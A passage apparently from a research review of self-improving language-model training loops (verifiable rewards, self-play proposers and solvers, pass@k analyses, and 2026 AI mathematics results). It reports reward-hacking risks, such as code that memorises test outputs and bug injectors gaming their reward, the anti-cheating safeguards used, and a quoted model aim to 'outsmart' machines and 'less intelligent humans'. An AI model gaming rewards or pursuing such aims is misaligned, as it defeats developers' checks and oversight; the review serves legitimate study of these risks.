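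Showing the conjecturer the unsolved targets seems to have mattered more. When it could write on any topic, it produced many difficult statements that were useless for solving the targets. This experiment also removed the guide, but the system did much better when only the guide was removed. So difficulty is a poor measure of a problem's training value, even when Lean verifies every proof. The proof checker could not direct the loop toward useful problems, so the loop relied on the researchers' list of targets.

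The frozen conjecturer, which resembles AlphaProof's use of a fixed Gemini model to write variants, helped at first, but the solver soon mastered the kinds of statement it wrote and ran out of new ones to learn from. With CISPO, the solver's attempts at a given statement became nearly identical, so it solved most statements either every time or never. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning too.

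Bailey and colleagues point out that the conjecturer's task is easier in formal mathematics, because it only has to write a statement and Lean checks the proof. In programming, the conjecturer would usually have to write the tests as well as the problem.

### Tests that pass wrong code

A test suite checks a program only on the inputs the test writer thought of. Suppose the task is to sort a list, and the tests try an empty list, a list already in order and one list out of order. A program that stores the three expected results passes every test but can't sort any other list. If the model finds such shortcuts, a loop that trains it on passing programs will make them more common.

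Wilf, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Propose, Solve, Verify*, replaced tests with formal verification using Verus, a tool for programs written in Rust. Each problem is a mathematical specification of what the program must do for every permitted input. The solver writes the program and a proof that it meets the specification, and Verus checks the proof. A proposer writes new specifications, using earlier ones labelled with the solver's success rate.

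They trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way for about a day on eight graphics processors, starting from 274 specifications and no human-written solutions. On a separate set of basic programming problems, it solved 25% at the first attempt, while ordinary expert iteration on the original specifications reached 11%. In another test, with 1,000 new specifications in total, the model reached 42% when proposing and training were spread over five rounds and 21% when they were done in one. Repetition helped much more here than Singh and colleagues found with a fixed set of human problems, perhaps because each round also produced new problems suited to the improved solver.

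To measure how much the verifier mattered, Wilf and colleagues trained the model on all of its solutions, right or wrong. Its first-attempt accuracy fell by about half on all three sets of problems. Verus can reject a correct program if it can't verify the proof, so the researchers used only accepted programs for training and avoided methods such as GRPO, which would have discouraged the model from writing correct programs that Verus had rejected.

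With formal verification, the hard part is writing the specification. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. The specification must also require the output to contain the same items as the input. For large, messy software, writing a complete specification can be very hard, which is why most training still relies on tests.

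Self-play can help even when the verifier is weak. *Test-Time Scaling with Weak Verifiers via Self-Play* compared ways of using extra computation to solve hard programming problems, with verifiers of different strengths. Its self-play method did best at every strength, and its lead widened as the verifier got weaker.

### Learning by breaking and repairing code

Wei, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL*, trained one language model with 32 billion parameters both to insert bugs into real software projects and to fix them. As the injector, the model explores a project, works out how to run the tests, introduces a bug, and removes or weakens the tests that would reveal it. As the solver, it receives the damaged project and the missing tests, and has to change the code until all the tests pass.

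The system checks each bug by running the code. The chosen tests must pass on the original project, some must fail once the bug is added, and weakening the tests must hide at least some of those failures. Each changed file must also contribute to the bug. To keep the solver from cheating, the system deletes the project's history, where the solver could look up the original code, and restores the original test files before grading, which undoes any edits the solver made to them. A failed repair can become a new, more tangled bug for the solver to attempt.

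The solver earns 1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The injector's reward depends on s, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

- −1 if the bug fails the checks
- −0.8 if the solver always succeeds or always fails
- 1 − 1.8s in all other cases

The formula rewards the injector most for bugs that the solver rarely fixes. But the solver gets only eight attempts per bug, so if the injector makes bugs too hard, the solver often fails all eight and the injector is penalised. Wei and colleagues calculate that the injector does best when it targets a solver success rate of about 20%.

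After self-play training, the model scored 10.4 points higher than the starting model on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 points higher on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. The gain on SWE-bench Verified is well above the benchmark's typical error of about 2 points. Both benchmarks use real software problems, with descriptions in ordinary language that the model had not seen in self-play training. The model also did better throughout training than one that practised in the same projects on human-written or human-curated problem descriptions and tests. Unlike the theorem-proving result of Bailey and colleagues, this result shows improvement on problems outside the training set.

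This loop used no human-written bug reports, but it made its new exercises from software that people wrote, and its checks require the injector to use test files already in each project. The starting model had not yet been through reinforcement learning, which leaves more room for easy gains. The run lasted only 150 training steps, too few to show where the improvement would stop.

When Wei and colleagues only asked the injector for bugs, it tended to make one-line changes, such as replacing a 0 with a 1, and the solver learned less from them. Telling the injector to remove substantial pieces of code worked better, and mixing in bugs made by undoing past changes to the project worked best. Rewarding the injector for bugs of the right difficulty made almost no difference compared with rewarding it for any valid bug. Wei and colleagues suspect that a success rate from eight attempts is too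 noisy to teach the injector much.

Wei and colleagues also explain why this kind of loop might not keep improving as self-play in Go does. A Go program can beat a strong opponent only by playing well, so each side's progress gives the other something to learn. An injector, however, can earn the highest possible reward without teaching the solver anything. It could write a test that passes at random 20% of the time, whatever the code does. More subtly, it could stick to one narrow skill and keep raising the difficulty, like a teacher who sets only longer and longer multiplications. The solver would then always succeed at the rate that maximizes the injector's reward, but would learn almost nothing beyond that skill.

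These strategies are theoretical, and a model might not discover them in a short run, but a more capable injector, or one trained for longer, could find them and make the training worse. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend tying the injector to large and varied collections of real code and keeping it close to its original instructions. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*SPADE*, 2026) also found such grounding critical in a system whose model writes entire training environments, including the code that checks the answers. They based the environments on documents sampled from a large pretraining corpus.

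## Does the training add new ability?

A language model that scores higher after training on its own successes may have learned to solve new problems, or it may have become more reliable at problems it could already solve sometimes. A loop can keep going for long only if training adds ability, so that each new success helps the model reach the next. Experiments on small open models test whether training adds ability by comparing a model before and after RLVR. The mathematics that AI systems produced in 2026 shows how far the strongest models have come, but those results are much harder to trace to one part of their training.

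### What the base model could already do

The usual test compares the pass@k curves of the trained model and its base model. If the trained model has learned to solve new problems, it should stay ahead however many attempts (k) both get. If it has only become more reliable, the base model should catch up as k grows.

With enough attempts per problem, the base model can even overtake the trained model. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems on 2% of attempts. Training raises the success rate to 60% on half of the problems and lowers it to 0.01% on the other half. Accuracy on the first attempt rises from 2% to 30%. But with 256 attempts per problem, the base model solves about 99 problems and the trained model about 51.

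*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern in models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but the base models usually overtook them when both were allowed tens to hundreds of attempts per problem. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 attempts.

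They also followed one 7-billion-parameter model as it trained on 2,000 competition problems, with 821 similar problems kept aside as a test. The table shows the percentage of problems it solved.

| Training steps | Training problems, 1 attempt | Training problems, 256 attempts | Test problems, 1 attempt | Test problems, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
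| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

The last 300 steps added 16 points to first-attempt accuracy on the training problems but only 3 on the test problems. By then the model was mostly learning things specific to the training set, which may partly explain why its coverage of other problems shrank.

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. The base model solved 23 of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school competition, at least once. The trained model solved 19, all among those 23. In one range of problems in a programming benchmark, the trained model solved one that its starting model missed, but missed four that its starting model solved.

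The ceiling does not come from the network's size. Yue and colleagues tested another 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from solutions written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1. It stayed above the base model at every k, but the added ability came from a teacher.

Yue and colleagues point to the number of possible actions to explain why RLVR would stall where AlphaGo Zero did not. A Go player has at most a few hundred legal moves, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every step of a long answer. RLVR therefore relies on the existing tendencies of a pretrained model, but these also limit the search, because most departures from them produce nonsense that earns no reward. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer training would overcome this limit.

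### ProRL and its re-test

*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) used GRPO for an unusually long time to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The training penalized the model for moving too far from a reference copy, which the researchers reset periodically so the model could keep moving. They reported that it learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed however often it tried.

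Wu and colleagues, four of whom had worked on ProRL, re-tested this with far more attempts, up to 8,192 per question in mathematics and 16,384 on some logic puzzles. For the second version of the ProRL model, the 3,404 questions divided as follows.

| Solved at least once by | Questions |
|---|---|
| both models | 2,388 |
| only the trained model | 48 |
| only the starting model | 175 |
| neither | 793 |

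Some of these differences are due to luck. If a model's success rate on a question is 1 in 8,192, a run of 8,192 attempts contains a correct answer 63% of the time, so two runs of the same model would also differ on some questions. But luck alone would produce about as many gains as losses, and the losses are 3.6 times as common.

Training made the model much more reliable. On one set of graph-colouring puzzles, it raised first-attempt accuracy from 12% to 96%, but with 2,048 attempts, both the original and trained models solved every puzzle. On puzzles about counting animals' legs, the trained model solved 28% on the first attempt and the original 4%, but after 1,024 attempts the trained model had solved 30% and the original 40%. In three other families of puzzles, an earlier ProRL model stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts Wu and colleagues tried. ProRL's claim therefore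 holds for a few tasks, mostly outside mathematics, and 39 of the 48 newly solved questions are also outside mathematics.

All the other trained models in the comparison also lost more questions than they gained. The changes were tiny for the two models with 14 billion parameters. Out of 2,950 questions, one gained 8 and lost 23, and the other gained 16 and lost 23.

### Is the verifier to blame?

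These experiments nearly all used GRPO or a close relative, so the narrowing might come from that algorithm and not from learning with a verifier. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, kept the verifier and changed the algorithm. An evolution strategy makes many copies of the model, changes each copy's weights slightly at random, and scores every copy. It then moves the original towards the changes that scored well:

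new weights = old weights + α · average of (z_i · ε_i)

Here ε_i is the random change to copy i, z_i measures how far that copy's score was above or below the average, and α sets the step size.

GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy more than the evolution strategy did with about the same amount of computation. But after training on school mathematics, the GRPO models did worse than their starting models at both 16 and 32 attempts in 15 of 18 comparisons. The evolution strategy raised the average at 1, 16 and 32 attempts, so a model can learn from a verifier's scores without losing coverage. But 32 attempts are too few to show whether the evolution strategy helped the model solve any problems that the starting model would not have solved in thousands of attempts.

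In a related comparison, Wu and colleagues applied supervised training and DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to the same base model and the same problems. Supervised training maintained or raised the number of questions solved within 256 attempts on all six benchmarks, while DAPO reduced it on four. On Minerva, DAPO solved more questions on the first attempt (41% to 36%) but fewer within 256 attempts (55% to 67%).

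### Teaching at the edge

A model learns nothing from GRPO on a problem it always fails, so one remedy is to supply a first correct solution. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* describes a method that does this in rounds. In each round, the researchers take 256 samples per problem to find problems the model rarely or never solves. A teacher writes worked solutions to 20 of these, ten just within the model's reach and ten just beyond it. The model trains on these solutions, then trains with ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty.

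After three rounds, the average share of test problems solved within 256 attempts rose by 9.8 points across five models. Ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. Counting each model separately, the trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the starting models had failed, but failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

The range of problems a model can solve can therefore grow without more parameters, at least with a teacher's help. However, the starting scores are suspiciously low. DeepSeek reported 86% on the 2024 AIME for one of the five models. Here, the same model got 0% on the first attempt and 16.7% with 256 attempts. The tests probably cut its long answers short. If so, part of the gain may come from learning to finish within the length limit.

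### A toy language in which every step is visible

With an ordinary language model, nobody can be sure that a "new" strategy was absent from the pretraining text. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided this problem in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by inventing a small language and pretraining a model only on that language.

The language has 20 letters and a list of rules that each let one letter stand for a short string. If b stands for dff, a solver may replace dff with b. The task is to shrink a long string to a single target letter. The pretraining data contained only steps that apply one rule. During reinforcement learning, the reward was 1 if the answer had the right format and ended in the target letter, and 0 otherwise.

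The model had only 256 tokens for each answer, too few to solve the harder problems one rule at a time, so it had to combine steps to solve them. For example, if ae shrinks to c and bc shrinks to a, then bae shrinks to a, and a model that has learned this can write one step instead of two.

The pretrained model made 1,024 attempts at each of the 32 problems in the two hardest groups and solved none. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems from these groups within 16 attempts. Early in training, its successes mostly used single rules. By about 12,500 training steps, valid combined steps were more common than single ones, and the model was reusing combinations it had found earlier.

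Abdulsalam and colleagues also tried the sample, filter and train recipe that STaR uses. The model improved faster at first and then levelled off. This recipe trains the model to copy successful answers whole, including any invalid steps that happened to do no harm. GRPO also trains on failed answers, so it discourages steps that appear more often in failures than in successes.

The pretraining data also mattered. When it rarely showed several shrinking steps in a row, the model never reliably learned to combine them, even if the data contained just as many shrinking steps overall. Abdulsalam and colleagues conclude that pretraining supplies the components and reinforcement learning combines them into procedures.

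They then repeated the experiment with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. They first taught it to remove one logic gate at a time, using made-up gate names so it could not rely on what it already knew. On four groups of 40 circuits that were too long to simplify this way, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 within 16 attempts. The starting model rarely solved any, even with 1,024 attempts. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that no example had shown and no training problem had required.

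The length limit makes the tasks in both experiments difficult. The starting model solved 39 of 40 circuits that fitted the limit, so it would probably have solved many of the longer ones with more room. Training gave it a faster way to do something it could already do slowly. This speedup still matters for an amplification loop, because it is the goal of distillation, and a model that needs one step instead of three can attempt longer problems within the same limit.

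### Which choices change

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked within individual answers for the gain from training. They ran Qwen3-4B-Base and an RLVR-trained version side by side on 120 AIME problems. The base model wrote each answer, except that the trained model supplied the next token wherever the two models preferred different ones.

| Who chooses the tokens | Correct on first attempt |
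|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model, forced to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Base model, with the trained model's choice wherever they disagree | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The models disagreed on about 4% of tokens, which is still about 250 tokens in an average answer, and borrowing only those recovered 90.5% of the gain. The opening word alone recovered 35%, perhaps because it starts the model on a longer and more careful answer, but the later choices contributed more.

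Most of the borrowed tokens were ordinary words. The trained model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write "Wait" at fixed places cut its accuracy by more than half. The trained model had apparently learned when checking was useful.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether training only sharpens the base model, as the theory of Huang and colleagues suggests it might. They used a sampling method that strongly favours answers that already have a high probability under the base model. This recovered 18% of the gain from training on an easier benchmark and brought no consistent improvement on AIME, though the method often failed to finish long answers.

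With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems, the trained model 61.4%, and the combination 67.5%. The combination's lead over the trained model is larger than chance would explain, but its lead over the base model could be luck. The trained model's choices therefore contain something useful that doesn't show up in its pass@k curve, because its answers have also become less varied. The combination runs two models at once, so each attempt takes more compute.

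### What pass@k cannot show

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program guessing at random has a 23% chance of getting a given problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 99.97% chance in 8,192. Models don't guess uniformly, but one whose wrong answers are more varied will hit the right number by accident more often. This favours base models in comparisons that allow many attempts, which are the ones they win.

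To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems each model solved. On a set of school problems, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25, and the trained model to 23 of 25. Of the six AIME problems they could judge, the base model had a sound solution to five and the trained model to four. So guessing does not explain their result, but they checked few problems, and they used far fewer attempts than the 8,192 in the re-test of ProRL. Guessing is less of a concern with programming problems, because a program is unlikely to pass a good set of tests by luck.

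A large k also assumes that someone has enough compute to generate all the attempts and can recognise a correct one. At 6,000 tokens per answer, 8,192 attempts take about 49 million tokens for one competition problem. A correct answer among thousands of wrong ones is of little use without a verifier to pick it out.

The distinction between reliability and ability also becomes less clear when a task has many steps. Suppose a proof needs ten steps in a row, and a model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will complete the proof about once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 90% per step, the model will succeed about 35% of the time. A pass@k test of each step would show that the base model could already do it. But unless something checks each step along the way, only the trained model can complete the whole proof in a practical number of attempts.

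### The record of 2026

Experiments with small models on competition problems can't show what the largest training runs can achieve. The research group Epoch AI designed its FrontierMath benchmark to stay difficult for years. When its hardest level, Tier 4, launched in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In September 2026, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version. Mathematicians wrote these problems and know the answers, so the score places the model at the level of leading specialists across many fields but doesn't show that it can surpass them.

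The theorems proved later in the year do show that, because nobody had the answers before then and no model could have found them in its pretraining text.

In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which many other results in computer science had assumed. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of simple logical conditions. The hypothesis held that every method for solving 3-SAT needs time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the proof came with a computer-checked Lean version and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

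In November, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that it claims shows the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. If so, multiplying two large n-by-n tables of numbers takes about n^2.25 operations, and no method can do fundamentally better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) explains that people had spent decades lowering the best known exponent from 3 to about 2.37, and many expected the true value to be 2.

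Four days earlier, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes can differ from a standard estimate. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. The next day, a group of independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers and confirmed that every step was valid.

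On the day of the announcement, Yates (2026) pointed out in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that experts still had to confirm that the theorem stated in Lean was really the Riemann hypothesis. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026).

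Human understanding has not kept up. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". A loop that trains on what Lean accepts does not need readable proofs, so it can produce results that mathematicians cannot follow.

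### How much people contributed

The human contribution varied by result. Alpöge guided the search for the Riemann proof, moving from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together. MoveTheNeedle.news reports that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof is better evidence of what an expert and a model can do together than of what the model would have done alone.

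People contributed less to some of the computer science results. Anthropic posted a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast new algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in a passage Scott Aaronson quotes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify.

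Even there, people had chosen the problem and developed the theory around it, and the models had learned from that work in pretraining. Still, these systems passed human level without human solutions to the problems they solved.

### Why the record does not isolate the loop

The results fit the idea that amplification and training on checked answers can take a model past human level. Progress has been extraordinary in mathematics, which has exact verifiers. But these systems differ from the models of 2025 in many ways besides their reinforcement learning.

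The pretraining of OpenAI's newer systems also changed. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI published a record of how well its base models predict unseen text, in this case its own code. The evaluation organisation METR used these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) to calculate that the models' loss, or prediction error, had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Reinforcement learning does not directly affect this measure, so the newer systems started from much better base models, though earlier loops may have helped to produce those base models.

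Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier, and Kaplan added that public estimates had typically been too high. Ord's round figure for pretraining a GPT-4-class model is about 10^25 operations, so the frontier moved a long way with perhaps ten times GPT-4's training compute or less.

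That matters to anyone who hopes to limit AI by capping training compute, but it doesn't show that the loop is the cause. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, the improvement between the launch of Tier 4 and the score of 97.6% would have been equivalent to an eightfold increase in compute for a lab whose actual compute stayed constant. Estimates like this tend to count any improvement that compute doesn't explain as "algorithmic", which includes better reinforcement learning but also better network designs, cleaner data and more efficient pretraining. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because finding better algorithms takes experiments.

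The timing of recent progress is weak evidence that the training adds new ability. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. It dates the change to April 2024, roughly when reasoning models emerged and leading labs began using more reinforcement learning. But OpenAI did not announce o1, its first reasoning model, until September 2024, so something else may have started the acceleration.

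The systems also use a lot of computation while working on a problem. A long search by a fixed model, with Lean rejecting every mistake, could account for part of their record even if training on the results added little. That would support premise 1 of the argument for the loop, that extra computation gets better answers, but not premise 2, that training can store the gain in a network of the same size.

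Reports of solved problems also usually leave out how many problems a system tried and how many attempts it made, so readers can't calculate a success rate. Pass@k at least avoids this limitation. FrontierMath is also more informative in this respect because every problem in the set counts towards the score.

A cleaner test would start with two copies of one frontier base model and train only one of them with reinforcement learning on checked answers. Both would then work on the same open problems with the same tools and the same amount of computation. Outside researchers can't run this test on GPT-6 or Claude, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't release the base models. They can run it on small open models, but the training runs behind the pass@k results were short by frontier standards. Yue and colleagues followed training for 450 steps on 2,000 problems, which doesn't show what a much longer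 run on a far larger and more varied set of problems would do.

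## Language models that set their own problems

Longer training runs need more problems, and people write them slowly. Two theorem-proving loops, one by Dong and Ma and the other by Bailey and colleagues, ease this shortage by training a proposer to write problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Lean checks every proof. Outside formal proof, such a system also needs the correct answer to each problem it invents.

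### An answer key from running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, get the answer key by running code. The proposer writes a short Python program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. The solver then gets one of three tasks:

- predict the output from the program and the input
- find an input that makes the program produce a given output
- write a program that fits a description and some examples of inputs and outputs, with half of the examples kept back to test the answer

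The system discards programs that crash, use certain risky packages, or give different outputs on two runs. It also shows the proposer some earlier problems and asks for different ones.

If s is the share of the solver's attempts that succeed, the proposer's reward is

reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

Zhao and colleagues say this formula favours moderate difficulty, but like R_solve in Bailey and colleagues' method, it gives the highest reward for the hardest problems that the solver still sometimes solves. The solver gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer, and both roles lose points for badly formatted output. A single network plays both roles, and each update trains it on both. Because some tasks are easier than others, training compares each reward only with the average for the same role and type of task.

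Starting from a 7-billion-parameter coding model in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the loop raised the average score on programming and mathematics benchmarks from 40.2 to 50.4. The best comparable model trained on human-curated problems scored 48.6. Most of the gain was in mathematics, which the training did not directly include.

Pretraining had probably already supplied some of this ability. When Zhao and colleagues started from the general-purpose Qwen2.5 base model of the same size, the loop raised its score from 39.8 to 46.8. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version of that model scored 46.7. The loop therefore replaced a lot of human-made training material, but it reached a level that developers could already reach with such material.

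When the researchers trained the solver but not the proposer, which just followed its instructions, the final score fell by only 1.4 points. It fell by 3 when they stopped showing the proposer its earlier problems. Variety seems to have mattered more than finely tuned difficulty, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that rewarding a bug-writing model for difficulty made almost no difference.

A Llama model with 8 billion parameters gained only 3.2 points. In one passage of its reasoning, it described an aim to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues take this as a sign that a loop without human-written tasks still needs human oversight, though one passage is weak evidence of how the model would act.

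### An answer key from a majority vote

Running code answers only questions about code. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, wanted a loop for ordinary mathematics questions, so they used the solver's most common answer as the key. They made two copies of a base model, one for each role, and trained them in turn. A round has four steps:

1. The proposer trains for five steps while the solver stays fixed.
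2. The proposer writes 8,000 questions, and the solver answers each one ten times. The most common answer becomes the key.
3. The system keeps a question only if between three and seven of the ten answers match the key.
4. The solver trains for 15 steps on the remaining questions, earning 1 for an answer that matches the key and 0 for any other.

If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer's reward is

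reward = 1 − 2 × |p − 1/2|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward peaks when half of the answers agree. Five matching answers out of ten earn 1, and nine earn 0.2. The aim is a success rate of about half, where each verdict carries the most information. But p measures agreement, and a question earns the full reward even if the answer that half of the samples share is wrong.

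The loop raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6 to 49.9. Training the same model on human-labelled problems raised it to 50.6, so self-made problems with uncertain answers were almost as useful over a short run. With an untrained proposer, the average rose only to 45.0, so about two-thirds of the gain depended on training the proposer. For the 8-billion-parameter version, about a third of the gain did.

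The 4-billion-parameter model improved for three rounds, then its score fell from 49.1 to 46.5 in the fourth. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after the first round. As the questions became harder, the answers chosen by vote became less reliable. Judged against GPT-4o's answers, they were right for 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third.

Wrong answer keys don't fully explain the decline. In another check, which used Gemini's answers as the reference, the smallest model began to get worse when 71% of its keys were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on their own output also harmed the models.

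When one network played both roles, its score peaked after a single round, and by the third round only 33% of its answer keys were right, compared with 49% for separate networks. Absolute Zero also uses one network for both roles, but it gets its answer key by running Python code, so a mistake the network makes in both roles does not get into the key.

### Why a vote rewards shared errors

A majority vote over a model's sampled answers works well when its mistakes are scattered. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the rest over dozens of wrong ones, the right answer wins easily. But all the samples come from the same weights, so one misconception can appear in many of them.

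Suppose a program prints round(2.5). Python prints 2, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. Out of 16 samples, suppose eight answer 3, five answer 2, and the other three all differ. If each answer's reward is the share of samples that agree with it, then:

| Answer | Samples | Reward for each | Compared with the average of 0.36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (wrong) | 8 | 0.50 | above |
| 2 (right) | 5 | 0.31 | below |
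| three other answers | 1 each | 0.06 | below |

GRPO raises the probability of answers with above-average rewards, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely. Once all 16 sampled answers are 3, each gets the maximum reward of 1. Every advantage is then zero, and the reward can no longer correct the mistake. A majority-vote reward has the same effect more abruptly, since it gives 1 to the answer 3 and 0 to every other answer.

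### Filtering the problems

Absolute Zero guards against this by filtering out badly behaved programs and comparing the solver's answers with Python's output. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) separated these two safeguards to see which one keeps a loop stable. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base to predict the output of Python programs it wrote.

The filter accepts a program only if it runs and gives the same output twice. The solver's reward depends on either the true output or agreement among 16 samples. The proposer gets a higher reward when the solver fails more often. The system judges failure against either the true output or the output the proposer claimed.

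Pu and colleagues repeated the experiment in a small artificial language with 15 operators, where every valid expression has exactly one whole-number result. The table shows accuracy on test problems for all seven configurations.

| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Filter | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| true output | true output | on | 0.71 | 0.61 |
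| true output | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| its own claim | agreement | on | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| true output | true output | off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| its own claim | true output | off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| true output | agreement | off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| its own claim | agreement | off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

With the filter on, agreement worked almost as well as the true output. This is surprising given the rounding example, but the most common answer for a short, well-defined program is probably right often enough for the vote to help.

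Without the filter, the solver failed on Python even when it was judged by the true output. The proposer wrote programs whose output depended on random ordering, side effects or the way Python displays decimals, so many problems had no stable answer to learn. The artificial language rules out such programs, and the same two configurations stayed close to their starting level in that language.

Without the filter, solvers judged by agreement failed in both languages. On Python, the samples agreed almost every time after only about 200 steps, but their answers were almost always wrong. Ambiguous problems contributed to the failure because they received more reward than clean ones, since the samples could most easily converge on a shared answer to them.

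On Python, the collapse was faster when only the proposer had access to the true output than when neither role did. Pu and colleagues explain that such a proposer writes clean, well-structured programs, on which samples converge quickly. Without a true output to check against, they can converge on a wrong answer. In the artificial language, however, the final score was higher for this configuration (0.38) than when neither role had the true output (0.18). Giving the true output only to the proposer may speed up the collapse without making the end result worse.

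The researchers then let the filter leak, admitting a fixed share of the programs it should have rejected. Neither role had access to the true output. With a 5% leak, the gap between the solver's reward and its real accuracy on the training problems rose from 0.16 to 0.44, yet accuracy on test problems barely changed, from 0.674 to 0.668. Test accuracy was still 0.651 at 20% but fell to 0.004 at 40%. A broader average that included other coding tasks did not show this collapse. It was still just above its starting level at 40% and dropped below it only at 70%.

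Loosening the filter late in training did not help either. A run with a strict filter for 150 steps and a 5% leak afterwards scored 0.481 at step 500, while the strict run scored 0.686. Yet a 5% leak from the start had only a small effect, so individual runs may vary a good deal.

Even with a perfect filter, the loop ran out of useful problems. The model improved quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly by practising on stored problems, and stopped improving after about 440 steps. By then fewer than 1% of the proposer's new problems entered the training pool, mainly because so few suited the solver's level. A problem can be valid without being worth solving, as the conjecturer's drift in theorem proving also showed.

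This filter relies on a real interpreter, whereas R-Zero's filter checks only how much the solver's answers agree with each other, so it can't detect a mistake that many samples share. The findings of Pu and colleagues therefore don't show that adding a filter always lets a language model judge itself safely. No program can run a question about history or medicine twice to confirm that it has a definite answer.

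### Games instead of written problems

A loop built on a competitive game needs no problem-writer or answer key. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one language model play both sides of noughts and crosses, Kuhn poker (a three-card game) and a negotiation game. The model reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers then tested it on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science.

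After 400 training steps, Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 34.0 to 44.5. A copy trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model reached 39.7. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the score to 43.4, so one very simple game was enough for nearly all of the gain.

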